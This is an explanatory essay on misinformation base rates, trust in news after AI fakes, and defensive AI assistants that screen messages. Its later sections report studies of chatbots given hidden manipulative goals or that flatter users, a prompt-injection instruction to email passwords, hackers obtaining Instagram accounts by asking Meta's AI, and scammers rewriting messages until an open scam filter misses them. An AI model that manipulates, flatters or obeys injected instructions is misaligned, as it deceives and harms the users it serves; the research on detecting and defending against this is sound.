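Even a small loss of trust in true news can do more damage than false news does, because there is so much more true news. Acerbi, Altay and Mercier (2022) made this argument in *Fighting misinformation or fighting for information?*, where they simulated a score that goes up when people accept reliable information and down when they accept misinformation, and compared ways of improving it. Misinformation was a small part of what people saw, so getting them to reject more of it hardly changed the score, while small changes in their trust of reliable news changed it a lot.

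In *Specific media literacy tips improve AI-generated visual misinformation discernment*, Guo, Swire-Thompson and Hu (2025) had 1,012 Americans rate their belief in 40 headlines from 0 to 10. Twenty were real headlines with real pictures, and twenty were false headlines with AI pictures. One group first read three tips for spotting AI images: look for odd details such as extra fingers, garbled text, and sharp subjects against blurry backgrounds. This group believed false headlines less than people who read no tips, by 0.73 points (3.62 instead of 4.35), but also believed real headlines less, by 0.50 points (4.40 instead of 4.90).

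The falsehoods lost more than the truths, so the tips look helpful. But if a share f of the headlines that people see in ordinary life is false, the average benefit per headline is

0.73 × f − 0.50 × (1 − f)

The table shows this calculation for 100 headlines, assuming that a point of belief in a false headline is as bad as a point of belief in a true one is good.

| False headlines per 100 | Points of false belief removed | Points of true belief lost | Net benefit |
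|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 49.5 | −48.8 |
| 5 | 3.7 | 47.5 | −43.9 |
| 20 | 14.6 | 40.0 | −25.4 |
| 41 | 29.9 | 29.5 | +0.4 |
| 70 | 51.1 | 15.0 | +36.1 |

The tips do as much good as harm when about 41% of headlines are false. This break-even share is 48% for the more general tips that another group in the same experiment read, such as to be sceptical and to notice one's emotions. The same calculation gives 47% for the standard news coverage of misinformation that Hoes and colleagues tested in the United States, and 23% for their American fact-checks that named the source.

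Estimates of the actual share of false news are far lower than any of these, and several are below 1% of the news people see. At that level, even a warning that eliminated all belief in false headlines would do little good. With one false headline in a hundred, it would remove 4.35 points of belief, and a drop of about 0.04 points in belief in each of the 99 true ones would cancel that.

This argument depends partly on whether the estimates still hold. Many of them predate ChatGPT and rely on lists of known unreliable websites, so they would miss a fake that arrives in a private message or a chatbot conversation. But false news could become ten times as common as those estimates suggest and still be well below the level at which most of these warnings would do as much good as harm.

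A better objection is that one false belief can do much more harm than one missing true belief. If 1% of news is false, the tips for spotting AI images would be worthwhile only if believing a falsehood were at least 68 times as bad as failing to believe a truth. If 5% is false, it would have to be at least 13 times as bad. Neither ratio is plausible for the headlines Guo and colleagues used, which were about accidents, funny stories and strange phenomena. But both are plausible when a cloned voice asks a grandmother to send her savings, because the worst she risks by doubting a genuine request is usually a delay while she calls her grandson back.

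The share of falsehoods also varies widely between channels. People who doubt every unexpected email about an unpaid parcel fee will miss almost no true information, but they will miss a lot if they treat the evening news the same way. The base-rate argument is therefore strongest against general suspicion of the news and has little force against suspicion of strangers who want money. Persuasive political chatbots fall in between. Hackenburg and colleagues found that most of what they say is true, so a listener who rejects everything will reject many accurate facts. But a chatbot can also mislead people with accurate facts by leaving out the ones that hurt its case, and a score that counts only true and false beliefs does not record that harm.

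Doubt also takes time. Guo and colleagues' participants spent a median of 12.3 seconds on each headline after reading the tips about AI images, compared with 10.3 seconds without them. In an article from UC Davis, communication researcher Cuihua Shen says that believing what we saw used to save mental effort. She calls making scepticism the default "so inefficient" because everyone must now question every picture to deal with a problem that individuals did not create.

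### Can people learn to doubt the right messages?

The counterargument is unconvincing if people can learn to doubt false messages without doubting true ones, and there are some signs that they can. *How News Coverage of Misinformation Shapes Perceptions and Trust* reports two experiments in which reading news coverage of misinformation made people trust news on social media less and news in print more. Much of that coverage blames social media, so readers seem to have directed their doubt at the source the articles blamed.

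Guo and colleagues' tips also made people partly selective in what they doubted. The median d′, a measure of how well people tell real from fake, was 0.40 among those who read tips about AI images and 0.25 among those who read none. General tips made no clear difference. But the people who read the AI image tips still believed real headlines less than before, and their improvement may not last. Image generators produce extra fingers and garbled text less often with each version, so people who rely on these signs will gradually miss more fakes.

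Persuasion techniques may go out of date more slowly. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, October 2026) analysed 214,646 claims in 51 languages that professional fact-checkers had examined. A language model listed the tactics in each claim, and the researchers grouped these into 48 strategies and then 13 broader types. Appeals to authority and to emotion each appeared in about 65% of the claims, and appeals to fear in 30%. In all 15 languages with enough claims to check, conspiracy theories, fabricated information and fear appeared together more often than chance would predict.

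Guo, Ye and colleagues used this to write a briefing on the 13 types, how common each one is and which tend to occur together. They also reminded readers that the use of a persuasive technique does not prove a claim false. Honest doctors also cite authority and sometimes frighten people, so a reader who learned only to spot the techniques might start to doubt the doctors.

They then tried the briefing on people and on simulated raters, and the two sets of results differ too much to combine. The people were 749 American adults, who each rated how believable 20 claims were on a scale from 1 to 7. Seven of the claims were true, and the other 13 were false claims written by AI. The simulated raters were copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, each pretending to be one of 50 American adults whose survey answers it was given. The main measure was the gap between the average ratings of true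 and false claims.

| Effect of the full briefing, compared with none | People | Simulated raters |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between true and false claims | +0.23 (could be chance) | +1.29 |
| Gap on unfamiliar claims | +0.42 | +1.38 |
| Belief in true claims | unchanged | +0.66 |
| Belief in false claims | −0.23 | −0.62 |

For people, the sharper judgement described in the title appeared only on claims they said were unfamiliar, where the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.80 points. On familiar claims, the briefing made almost no difference (+0.04). "Unfamiliar" also means different things in the two columns. People rated their own familiarity with each topic after the briefing, which could have influenced their answers. The figure for the simulated raters covers claims on which the model reported having no reliable facts.

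Few people seem to have used what the briefing taught them. When explaining their ratings of false claims, people who had read the briefing named one of its strategies 4.1% of the time, compared with 1.3% for those who had read nothing. Only 85% of the people assigned to a strategy briefing finished the experiment, compared with 92% of the rest, so those who stayed may have been unusually motivated.

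People who received a briefing believed true claims about as much as people who did not. Average belief was between 5.08 and 5.09 in all five groups, even when people learned the strategies without the reminder. Among the simulated raters, the reminder mattered for one model. When Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash learned the strategies alone, its belief in true claims fell from 5.26 to 4.82, while its belief in false ones did not fall. Adding the reminder fixed this.

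The base-rate argument sets a very strict test, however. If 1% of claims are false, a drop of only 0.0023 points in belief in each true claim would cancel the benefit of lowering belief in each false claim by 0.23 points. An experiment with 749 people cannot detect a loss that small, so it cannot show that the briefing would do more good than harm in ordinary news. It does show that when 65% of the claims were false, any loss of belief in true claims was far smaller than the loss of belief in false ones. A briefing like this would be most useful to people who often face unfamiliar claims from unreliable sources.

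Guo, Ye and colleagues also tested what happens when manipulators use the playbook. They used only simulated raters because they did not want to show people so much deliberately persuasive falsehood. They had AI write 2,000 false claims, some with the playbook, which raised average believability from 2.68 to as much as 2.94. Briefing the simulated raters lowered belief in the 2,000 claims by 0.60 points on average, more than the playbook's gain of up to 0.26. But in the earlier comparison, simulated raters had responded to the briefing more than five times as strongly as people did. If the briefing lowered people's belief in the improved falsehoods by only 0.23 points, as it did for the original ones, it would roughly cancel that gain.

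## When trust falls generally, do trusted sources gain?

Before the 2024 American election, the economist Filipe Campante read coverage of deepfakes and wondered whether they might help good newspapers, since trustworthiness "becomes very valuable" when it is scarce. He told this to the journalism site Nieman Lab, in an article that beSpacific reposted as *Trusted news sites may benefit in an internet full of AI-generated fakes*. He and three colleagues, including a data scientist at the Munich newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung (SZ), modeled the idea and tested it on SZ's readers. They published a working paper, *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2025), and gave fuller results in slides with the same title (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2026).

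### Why demand could rise while trust falls

In the model, readers want accurate reports, so they use an outlet less when its reports have a higher variance (average squared error). If AI fakes raise every outlet's variance by the same amount, demand for high-quality outlets falls. But if a trustworthy outlet can limit its own increase to a small enough fraction of that amount, demand for it rises.

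Suppose a reader estimates how many people attended a protest by combining a newspaper's estimate with a website's. The newspaper is typically wrong by 2,000 people and the website by 3,000, so their variances, counting in thousands, are 4 and 9. If the two estimates are independent, the best method is to weight each in inverse proportion to its variance. Now suppose AI fakes add 16 to both variances, or only 5 to the newspaper's if it checks its pictures and sources well enough.

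| | Newspaper's typical error | Website's typical error | Weight on the newspaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 2,000 | 3,000 | 69% |
| With AI, newspaper does no extra checks | 4,500 | 5,000 | 56% |
| With AI, newspaper checks carefully | 3,000 | 5,000 | 74% |

In the last row, the newspaper makes bigger mistakes than it used to, so the reader is right to trust it less. She still relies on it more than before, because the website's mistakes have grown by a larger proportion. This happens only when α is below 4/9, the ratio of the two original variances. If α is above 4/9, she relies on the newspaper less than before, even if it does some checking and the website does none.

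In Campante and colleagues' model, outlets also choose what to charge and how much to spend on limiting the damage from misinformation. High-quality outlets spend more to limit it. The most trusted outlets can then raise their prices and still sell more, while less trusted ones have to charge less. Misinformation therefore gives trusted outlets more market power.

The weights in the table add up to 100%, so they leave out readers who give up on news altogether. They also leave out readers who get a newspaper's reporting without visiting its site. Sandrini and Somogyi (2023), in *Generative AI and deceptive news consumption*, model people who can read news on an outlet's own site or through an AI portal. In their model, early improvements in AI harm news outlets, help deceptive ones and reduce the incentive to produce news. Once AI is good enough, further improvements benefit readers but still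 not news outlets. So a good reputation may be worth little to a newspaper if its readers get their news elsewhere.

### The trial with Süddeutsche Zeitung

Between 25 February and 9 March 2025, SZ invited subscribers by email and 1% of its website visitors by pop-up to take a short quiz. Half of the 17,199 participants, chosen at random, saw three pairs of pictures and had to say whether AI had made the left one, the right one, both or neither. The other half saw similar pairs of real photographs and had to say which countries they came from.

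People who took the AI quiz got 28% of the answers right, compared with 25% expected from guessing, and more than a third got all three questions wrong. The group that took the other quiz got 88% right. Both groups then answered questions about misinformation and trust.

The AI quiz raised concern about disinformation by 0.3 standard deviations, from about 5.5 to 5.7 on a scale from 0 to 6. Trust in all six outlets and platforms in the survey fell slightly.

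| | Average trust (0 to 3) | Fall in points | Fall in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| SZ | 2.90 | 0.019 | 0.06 |
| ARD/ZDF (public broadcasters) | 2.79 | 0.023 | 0.05 |
| Bild (tabloid) | 0.79 | 0.049 | 0.06 |
| Instagram | 0.74 | 0.047 | 0.07 |
| TikTok | 0.25 | 0.020 | 0.04 |
| X | 0.24 | 0.031 | 0.06 |
| Combined index | 1.36 | 0.037 | 0.09 |

The 2025 paper reports that trust fell by 0.1 standard deviations, while the 2026 slides report 0.05. The larger number matches the combined index, and the smaller one is typical of single outlets. People differ less on an index of several answers than on one answer, because some of their individual quirks cancel out, so a similar fall in points is a larger fraction of a standard deviation on the index.

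The model requires trust in SZ to fall by less than trust in the alternatives. Measured in points, it fell by only slightly less. Relative to starting levels, the difference is large, with trust falling by less than 1% for SZ, about 6% for Bild and Instagram, and 13% for X. But these percentages depend on where the scale puts its zero, and measured in standard deviations, SZ did no better than the others.

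About 6,000 participants had agreed to let SZ track their browsing and subscriptions. Over the next three days, taking the AI quiz increased daily visits by an estimated 2.5% compared with the other group, or about one extra visit in total for every three readers. The gain then shrank, and after the fifth day it was too small to distinguish from chance in any single five-day period. The readers did not look at more articles about AI, so the quiz had not simply made them curious about the subject.

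Five months later, the share who still subscribed was 1.1 percentage points higher in the AI quiz group, a difference of fewer than 40 people. About 4% of the other group had cancelled, so the cancellation rate was almost a third lower in the quiz group. Campante and colleagues estimate that better retention is worth €456,000 a year to SZ. They must be assuming that the quiz would work equally well on many other subscribers.

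The quiz did not change the average price that participants said they would pay for a subscription. But an article for Digital Content Next, a trade body for publishers, reports that readers who struggled most with the quiz visited SZ about 4% more, were willing to pay 3.5% more and did not lose trust in the paper (Price, 2025, *AI increases misinformation–and the value of trusted news*). This would fit the model, since people who can't spot fakes need help most. However, the study did not randomly assign who found the quiz hard. In the 2026 results, the effects on visits and retention were larger among people who found it hard, but the gap between them and everyone else could easily be due to chance.

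In February 2026, a follow-up survey of a different sample of 1,683 people found no remaining effect on concern (−0.017 standard deviations, p = 0.77) or on trust in any outlet. The survey was large enough to rule out an effect on concern even half the size of the original one. It could not have shown much about trust in SZ, because respondents rated their trust in the paper at an average of 2.997 out of 3. It would not be surprising if the concern faded but the subscribers stayed, since someone who decides once not to cancel can remain a subscriber for months without thinking about AI again.

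### Was it fear of fakes that kept readers?

SZ itself gave people the quiz, so some may have stayed because they appreciated the newspaper's warning rather than because other sources now looked worse. The current-affairs quiz rules out the simpler explanation that people stayed because they enjoy quizzes. Difficulty alone doesn't seem to explain the result either, since people who found the current-affairs quiz hard behaved much like those who found it easy. But no group got the same warning from someone else, so the results don't separate gratitude to SZ from doubt about its rivals.

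A second trial could help, because it was designed to teach readers how to spot deepfakes rather than just give them a test they were bound to fail. *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption* (Campante and colleagues, 2025) is a registered plan to divide about 150,000 SZ subscribers into three groups. The first would get an email with an article that explains how to spot deepfake videos and includes a quiz, the second an email with an ordinary news story, and the third no email. The trial was due to end on 1 October 2025, and the team has not published any results.

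Both trials mainly concern people who already pay for SZ. *AI Misinformation and Trust in News* (Campante, 2025), the first trial's registration, set out a plan to compare subscribers with other visitors, but 94% of participants were subscribers. With only 1,004 non-subscribers, the trial provides little evidence on whether doubt wins a newspaper new readers. The limited evidence available suggests that it doesn't. The extra visits came from the people who had visited SZ most often, about eleven times a day, while those who had visited about once every three days did not visit any more than before.

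SZ is also an unusually strong brand. It is Germany's largest newspaper apart from the tabloids, and it broke the Panama Papers story about offshore companies. Its readers had good reason to think it would check a picture before printing it. An outlet may not benefit in the same way if readers suspect its own pictures, as many did in the newsletter experiment by Adena and colleagues.

### What the wider public does

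Across whole populations, growing worry about fakes has not so far sent people to established news sites. The Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026) draws on a survey of about 97,500 people in 48 markets. Concern about what is real and fake online rose by 4 points in a year, to 62%. The share who trust most news most of the time fell by 3 points to 37%, the lowest since the series began in 2015. Yet only 51% now use news organisations' own websites or apps, 12 points fewer than in 2020, and 54% get news from social media and video networks. The share who pay for online news stayed at 17% in the 20 countries where the institute tracks it.

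The model is partly right, because trust in the most popular news brands has held up better than trust in news generally. In the five countries where general trust fell most, it fell much further than trust in any single brand. Jim Egan, the report's lead author, says in a University of Oxford article that people still largely trust the news providers they know best. Part of the general decline may come from people changing where they get their news without changing their opinion of any source. Only 22% of people trust news on social media, so someone who starts getting more of her news there may say she trusts "the news" less.

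Trusted brands have kept people's trust but lost some of their attention. The Reuters Institute concludes that "convenience appears to trump concern". Most people on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok see news while they are there for something else, and the share of people who are very interested in news has fallen by 13 points since 2021. In the model, readers want accuracy. That describes the people the institute calls news lovers, who still use and pay for news about as much as before but have shrunk from 29% to 22% of the public. This resembles the result at SZ, where only heavy readers visited more. But national trends have many causes and can't show what would have happened to news sites if people had worried less.

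People might still go back to a trusted outlet when they doubt a particular story. In the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey, 38% said they would check such a story with a news source they trusted, compared with 14% for social media and 9% for AI chatbots, according to Press Gazette. *How the public checks information it thinks might be wrong*, from the institute, puts the figure at 43% by adding people who would look for traditional news outlets through a search engine or social media. Trusted news is the most common answer, but most people don't give it, and some of those who do may never check.

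General distrust also seems to make people less likely to check a story with a news outlet. People who trust most news are more likely to say they would do so. About half of people would in the high-trust countries of Denmark, Finland and Sweden, but fewer would in France, Italy and Spain, where trust is lower. These are only correlations, but they suggest that people who lose trust turn to a reliable source only if they already have one in mind. Many people don't have one. Among the fifth of respondents who could not place themselves on the political left, right or centre, 29% didn't know how they would check a doubtful story.

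### Newcomers without a reputation

When people retreat to sources they know, honest newcomers lose out. Suppose nearly all established sellers in the supplement market are honest but most new ones are manipulators. A reader who buys only when she is at least 80% sure of a claim will buy only from established sellers, so honest newcomers never get to show her that their products work. New freelancers face the same difficulty when employers give more weight to past jobs and less to proposals.

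A newcomer could try to earn trust by giving accurate information away, but AI makes this less convincing too. Suppose readers start to trust a website after 200 accurate articles, and a manipulator could then make £5,000 from a single lie. If each article costs £100 to produce, building the reputation costs £20,000 and he would lose money. If AI cuts the cost to £1 an article, he pays £200 and makes a profit of £4,800. Honest and dishonest websites could then both afford a long list of accurate articles, so readers couldn't use it to tell them apart. Readers would have to look for a record that AI can't produce cheaply, such as decades of publication or a major investigation, and old newspapers are more likely to have one.

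Newcomers still find audiences online. The Reuters Institute found that 27% of people get some news from individual creators who focus on news, and Kanał Zero, a Polish start-up that publishes on YouTube, has 2.2 million subscribers. But people value creators mainly for being entertaining, relatable and easy to understand, and rate them lower on trustworthiness. Only 3% rely on creators alone for news, and those who follow creators use more traditional media than the average person. A charming newcomer can therefore win an audience that doesn't fully trust him, but one who is accurate and dull will find it harder, and will probably have the most trouble reaching the people most worried about manipulation.

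### Retreating to one's own side

People may also retreat to sources that share their politics. In *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), the AI safety researcher Beth Barnes argued that highly persuasive AI would give people a reason to limit themselves and their children to material that matched their ideology, for fear that another side's AI would manipulate them. In an extreme case, society could split into isolated groups that cooperate badly and no longer learn from one another. In her pessimistic scenario, people defend themselves against bots mainly by assuming that anyone they haven't met isn't a real person, which is hard to keep up. Barnes wrote this before ChatGPT existed and presented it as a possible outcome, not the most likely one.

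Even a careful reader can favour her own side, because she has to judge sources partly by what she already believes. Suppose she is 80% sure that a new tax will cost jobs. Two unfamiliar websites report on it, and she thinks each is equally likely to be reliable (right 90% of the time) or worthless (right half the time). If the first reports that the tax will cost jobs, she should raise her estimate that it is reliable from 50% to 60%. If the second reports that it won't, she should lower her estimate to 34%. A neighbour who is 80% sure of the opposite should rank the two websites the other way round. If both people then respond to a rise in fakes by keeping only the source they trust more, they will stop seeing each other's evidence, and each will think they chose the more accurate source.

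In the 2026 Reuters Institute survey, 45% of respondents said they preferred news that doesn't take sides, more than twice the share who preferred news that shares their point of view. Support for impartial news has fallen since 2020, however. These answers are only mildly reassuring, because someone who agrees with a biased source may well think it impartial.

Better evidence comes from asking people where they would check a doubtful story, and the answers differ between countries. In Britain, Denmark and Germany, the Reuters Institute found that public broadcasters dominate the answers, along with serious newspapers that many of their political opponents also trust. If people there fall back on the sources they know, supporters of different parties will often end up with the same ones. In the United States, one of the most commonly named sources is Fox News, which many people in the centre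 and on the left distrust. Only 25% of Americans, and 15% of those on the right, trust most news. Barnes's fear is therefore more plausible in the United States than in countries with a widely trusted broadcaster.

The trial with SZ can't show whether subscribers who visited the newspaper more after failing to spot AI pictures were looking for accurate news, news from people who think as they do, or both. Nieman Lab describes SZ as centre-left, comparable to *The New York Times* or *The Guardian*. Campante and colleagues plan to study next how partisanship interacts with AI misinformation.

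## Could AI assistants do the discounting for people?

People who rely on a few familiar sources avoid much manipulation, but they also stop hearing from honest strangers. They would lose less if someone could read every message for them, mark the manipulative ones and let the others through. A defensive assistant is an AI system that checks, filters or comments on incoming messages for the person who receives them. The aim is to help people doubt selectively instead of doubting everything. An employer with sixty applications cannot investigate them all, but an AI system can read every one at very little cost.

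### What an assistant would do to the supplement market

When half of the 200 supplement sellers are manipulators, the honest sellers make 50 claims, all true, and the manipulators make 100, half of them true by luck. Suppose the reader has an assistant that blocks 90% of the manipulators' claims and mistakenly blocks 10% of the honest sellers'.

| Assistant | Manipulators' claims that get through | Honest claims that get through | Share of these that are true |
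|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 50 | 67% |
| Stops 90% of manipulators' claims | 10 | 45 | 91% |
| Stops 50%, after manipulators adapt | 50 | 45 | 74% |

The better assistant puts her in the same position as if only one seller in ten were a manipulator. If she buys only when she is at least 80% sure, she can now act on 55 claims, whereas before she bought from nobody. Once manipulators adapt, she should go back to buying from nobody. If she doesn't notice the change, she will trust the claims that get through 17 percentage points too much. To keep those claims above her 80% threshold, an assistant that blocks a tenth of honest claims must also block at least 70% of manipulators' claims.

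The assistant also makes manipulation more expensive. If it blocks nine in ten of a manipulator's messages, and each costs 3 pence to send, he spends 30 pence for every one that reaches a reader. Each delivered message earns him a penny for every percentage point of reader confidence above 50, so manipulators would stop joining once readers' confidence in the messages they receive had fallen to 80%. Without the assistant, manipulators would keep joining until it had fallen to 53%.

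An assistant's usefulness also depends on what it does with the claims it stops. Even the better assistant stops half of all true claims, mostly from manipulators who happen to sell something that works. If it puts the claims it stops in a separate folder, the reader can still give each one a 53% chance of being true. If it deletes them, she cannot tell whether a seller's claim was stopped or an honest seller stayed silent because the product is useless. By the measure used earlier, the average seller removes 33% of her uncertainty when she has no assistant, 44% when the assistant marks suspicious claims, and 25% when it deletes them.

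### Who would run the assistant?

Proposals differ over who decides what counts as manipulation and how much the assistant knows about its user. In *Risks from AI persuasion*, Barnes favoured two approaches. Society could learn to distinguish manipulative AI systems from usefully informative ones, then ban or label the manipulative ones. Developers could also build personal filters that sort content the same way. She imagined a browser extension that shows only content from certified humans or certified truthful AIs, and another that rewrites text and video to keep the ideas but remove the charisma. Independent groups would set the standards for truthfulness. She thought people should adopt such filters before AI becomes very persuasive, because whoever controls the persuasive systems could later take over any attempt to certify the truth.

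Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, relies less on a shared standard. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he argues that each person needs AI that runs on their own device and is "explicitly loyal to them". He admits that getting everyone to adopt it quickly would be very difficult, so he would start with politicians, civil servants and programmers, whose decisions affect everyone else.

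His example is Message Checker, a Taiwanese app that scans messages on the user's phone. According to mashdigi's *Gogolook launches a new anti-fraud app*, Gogolook released it free in Taiwan in October 2023, after launching it in Brazil. The app collects notifications from different messaging services and looks for phishing links, suspicious text and risky cryptocurrency addresses. It uses Gogolook's list of dangerous websites, the work of fact-checking organisations and a database of cryptocurrency transactions. Such lists work well against already reported scams but help little against a new and misleading argument about tax.

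Meta (2026) describes a similar tool, Scam Alert, which it began testing with some WhatsApp users in August. Users who turn it on download a small model trained on scam conversations that other users reported. The model checks messages from people outside the user's contacts and shows a warning that the sender can't see. The user can block the sender, report them, keep talking, or mark the chat as trusted, which permanently removes the warning.

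Meta receives only anonymous totals of the warnings and of what users did next, and uses them to estimate how many warnings are false alarms. This estimate could be too high, because a victim who completely believes the scammer will also mark the chat as trusted.

In *Guardian Angels*, the essayist Gwern (2025) proposes a much more personal assistant. His great-aunt received so many scam calls that she stopped trusting herself with the phone and had her daughter screen everything. Gwern expects to need similar help himself within a few years. His "guardian angel" would be a language model that imitates one user's personality, values and preferences, screens all of that person's messages and does much of their work.

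To make one, Gwern would train a model to predict the next word in the user's own emails, chats and other records, without giving it the usual general-purpose chatbot personality. The model would keep updating its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, as new text arrived, a technique called dynamic evaluation. An ordinary chatbot's weights stay fixed after training, so its user's corrections do not change them. Mixing in some old training data would keep the model from forgetting earlier skills. Several separately trained copies would show how certain the system was about what the user wanted. When it was unsure, it would ask the user and train on the answer, so it would not need to ask again.

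He thinks this training would also help against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI will read. A general chatbot serves anyone for any purpose, so an instruction to email someone's passwords to a stranger could be legitimate for some user. A guardian angel would serve a known user, so it would treat the instruction as a person treats a phishing email, as a stranger's request that it has no reason to obey.

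Gwern calls this part speculation, and he planned to start in summer 2026 with a simple prototype trained on his own writing. People do obey phishing emails, which weakens the analogy. A faithful imitation of his great-aunt might fall for the same calls that made her hand over the phone. He wants the model to improve on its user, but in her case it would have to improve most where her own records show the worst judgement. Continual training also gives attackers another way to manipulate the model, because they can send text that it will learn from.

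Gwern disagrees with Buterin about running AI assistants at home. He argues that most people don't want to maintain a server, and that a server at home is exposed to power cuts, theft and nosy relatives. He would put each assistant on a tamper-proof cloud server with an encrypted connection to its user.

### What happens when people get help

Early experiments showed that people could use an AI's verdict badly. In *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2024) trained a lie detector on 1,536 short written statements about people's weekend plans, half of them false. They then asked 2,040 people to judge one statement each, with a 50 pence bonus for a correct answer. Some saw the detector's verdict automatically, and others could buy it for 5 pence. The percentages below are calculated from the accusation rates the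 paper reports.

| | False statements called lies | True statements called lies |
|---|---|---|
| People without the detector | 16% | 23% |
| People who all saw its verdict | 37% | 24% |
| People who could buy its verdict | 33% | 31% |
| The detector alone | 81% | 47% |

When everyone saw the detector's verdict, accusations rose from 19% of statements to 30%, and almost all of the increase fell on false statements. When people could choose whether to buy the verdict, they also accused more honest writers. Buyers followed 85% of the detector's "lie" verdicts, compared with 40% among people who saw the verdict without asking for it. The detector wrongly flagged nearly half of the honest writers, so buyers relied on it too much.

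AI fact-checks of news headlines caused a similar problem in a 2024 experiment by Matthew DeVerna and colleagues. People believed true headlines less when the AI wrongly labeled them false, and believed false headlines more when its verdict was uncertain.

Later work suggests that assistants can strengthen true beliefs as well. In *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025), people who received personalised replies from an AI moved closer to the truth than a control group, on both true and false statements. Professional fact-checkers rarely confirm that something is true. According to *Fact-check?* (2026), only 11% of PolitiFact's articles and 29% of Snopes's end in a verdict of true or mostly true. An assistant that answers whatever its user asks could confirm far more true claims, and many people on X already ask Grok, the site's AI assistant,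 whether a post is accurate.

Conversations are harder to check than headlines because a manipulative adviser can change tactics mid-conversation. In *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026), 120 people made four decisions with an AI adviser's help. They chose whom to hire, which files to let a coding assistant access, which strategy to present to a board and which fund to invest in. In two of the four decisions, the adviser had a hidden goal, such as selling a fund with a high broker's fee. Some participants also had a "warden", a second AI model that read the conversation and could send them private warnings but not block anything.

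Manipulative advisers got their way 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% with one. But the warden also made people with honest advisers 8.6 percentage points less likely to reach the decision the advisers were helping them toward. In the hiring task, it often mistook ordinary discussion of the candidates for steering. In the investment task, it treated honest advice about expected returns as suspicious, which reinforced the fears of people who were already too worried about the worst case. Some of its other warnings did little harm. For example, people who became wary of an honest coding assistant usually offered it single files instead of a whole folder.

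If following manipulative advice is as bad as missing good advice, then by these figures a warden does more good than harm once about 20% of advisers are manipulative. For the tips on spotting AI images, the same calculation put the threshold at 41% of headlines. If only 1% of advisers were manipulative, following manipulative advice would have to be about 24 times as bad as missing good advice for a warden to do more good than harm. So a warden makes more sense for conversations with unknown brokers than for chats about recipes.

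Wachowiak and colleagues also ran 16,212 simulated conversations in which AI models played the users. Manipulators succeeded 34.7% of the time with no warden, 13.5% with a weak warden and 10.8% with one as capable as the manipulator. Gemma 3 4B, which is small enough to run on a good laptop, was one of the two wardens with the best balance of protection and false alarms. These results are encouraging for Buterin's plan, at least against today's manipulators. But no single model predicted real people's decisions well, and wardens harmed honest advice more in the simulation, making it succeed 14.8 percentage points less often.

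A larger trial found an even stronger benefit but did not test whether labels also make people distrust honest advice. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people asked for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim. Some saw labels on manipulative replies, with the relevant words highlighted and an explanation of the chatbot's possible aim. Their beliefs moved 78% less toward the hidden aim than those of people who saw no labels. But every chatbot in the trial was manipulative, as if Anna and Ben had been tested only on false headlines, so the result doesn't show whether the labels sharpened people's judgement or made them doubt any chatbot that carried them.

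The form of a warning also matters. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) tested four kinds on 150 people who were planning a trip and preparing a work presentation with a chatbot that flattered them, favoured certain brands or steered them in other ways. People who got no warning followed 71.7% of the recommendations the chatbot steered them towards. When an animated dog warned them as the manipulation happened, they followed 53.7%. A version that also made people respond to each warning had no clear effect, nor did two that briefed them beforehand. With about 30 people in each group, the trial could easily have missed smaller benefits.

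Participants could also flag manipulative replies themselves, but 80% never did. The dog's warnings changed what participants did, but those who got them were no more aware of manipulation afterwards than the others. A defensive assistant is meant to protect people without their having to spot manipulation themselves, but its users may be no safer when they have to manage without it.

### How assistants fail, and what might fix them

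An assistant that guesses can pass on a falsehood or reject a truth without showing any uncertainty. The lie detector that von Schenk and colleagues built was wrong about a third of the statements, but it labeled each one true or false, and people had to judge how reliable it was. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite an experiment in which a monitor's mistakes led people away from accurate content.

An assistant could instead show how sure it is. Comparing the several copies Gwern proposed would help, since disagreement among them would reveal a likely guess, although they could all make the same mistake. Barnes suggested guaranteeing a model's truthfulness in narrow areas first and then expanding them. Whichever method developers use, they need to word "I'm not sure" carefully, because the AI's unsure answers in DeVerna and colleagues' study raised people's belief in false headlines.

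An assistant may also judge the sender unfairly. Wachowiak and colleagues warn that a warden could be more suspicious of some groups or value systems than of others. *From Leniency to Suspicion* (2026) tests AI fact-checkers for one such bias by showing them the same claim from accounts that differ only in the owner's job, such as accountant or line cook. Developers could run similar paired tests before releasing an assistant. Otherwise, honest people with unimpressive profiles could lose their audience again, this time because the assistant is biased against them.

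Attackers can aim their messages at the assistant as well as at the person. Gwern thinks developers were little closer to a general defence against prompt injection in 2026 than in 2021, and cites a case of hackers gaining access to Instagram accounts by asking Meta's AI for it. Limiting what the assistant can do is a more modest remedy than his guardian angel. Wachowiak and colleagues' warden could only send its user a note, and Scam Alert can only show a warning. An attacker who fools either one gets a bad message through but cannot make the assistant send out passwords.

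Meta publishes the weights of Scam Alert's model so that outside researchers can confirm that it looks only for scams. But scammers can also download the weights and rewrite a message until the model no longer flags it. An assistant that stops 90% of manipulative messages could then end up stopping only half. To counter this, Meta delivers the model separately from the app so that it can send out improved versions quickly.

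Flattery is a subtler problem because users enjoy it. In Poonsiriwong and colleagues' trial, people flagged flattery only 4% of the time and followed 77% of the recommendations that came with it. Barnes predicted in 2021 that assistants trained on users' ratings would learn to give strong arguments for what the user already believes and weak versions of the opposing case. A flattering assistant would question claims its user dislikes, even when they are true, and let through false claims the user likes.

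Some people may choose such an assistant deliberately. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) cites preliminary research in which Republicans on X tended to ask Grok for fact-checks instead of Perplexity, a more neutral AI service. Barnes proposes that developers stop training on simple user ratings and pay experts to check whether an explanation is correct, which costs more than asking people whether it convinced them. Gwern proposes fixing most faults in chatbots by making the model more like its user, but that could make this problem worse, because a model that perfectly imitated a partisan would be partisan too.

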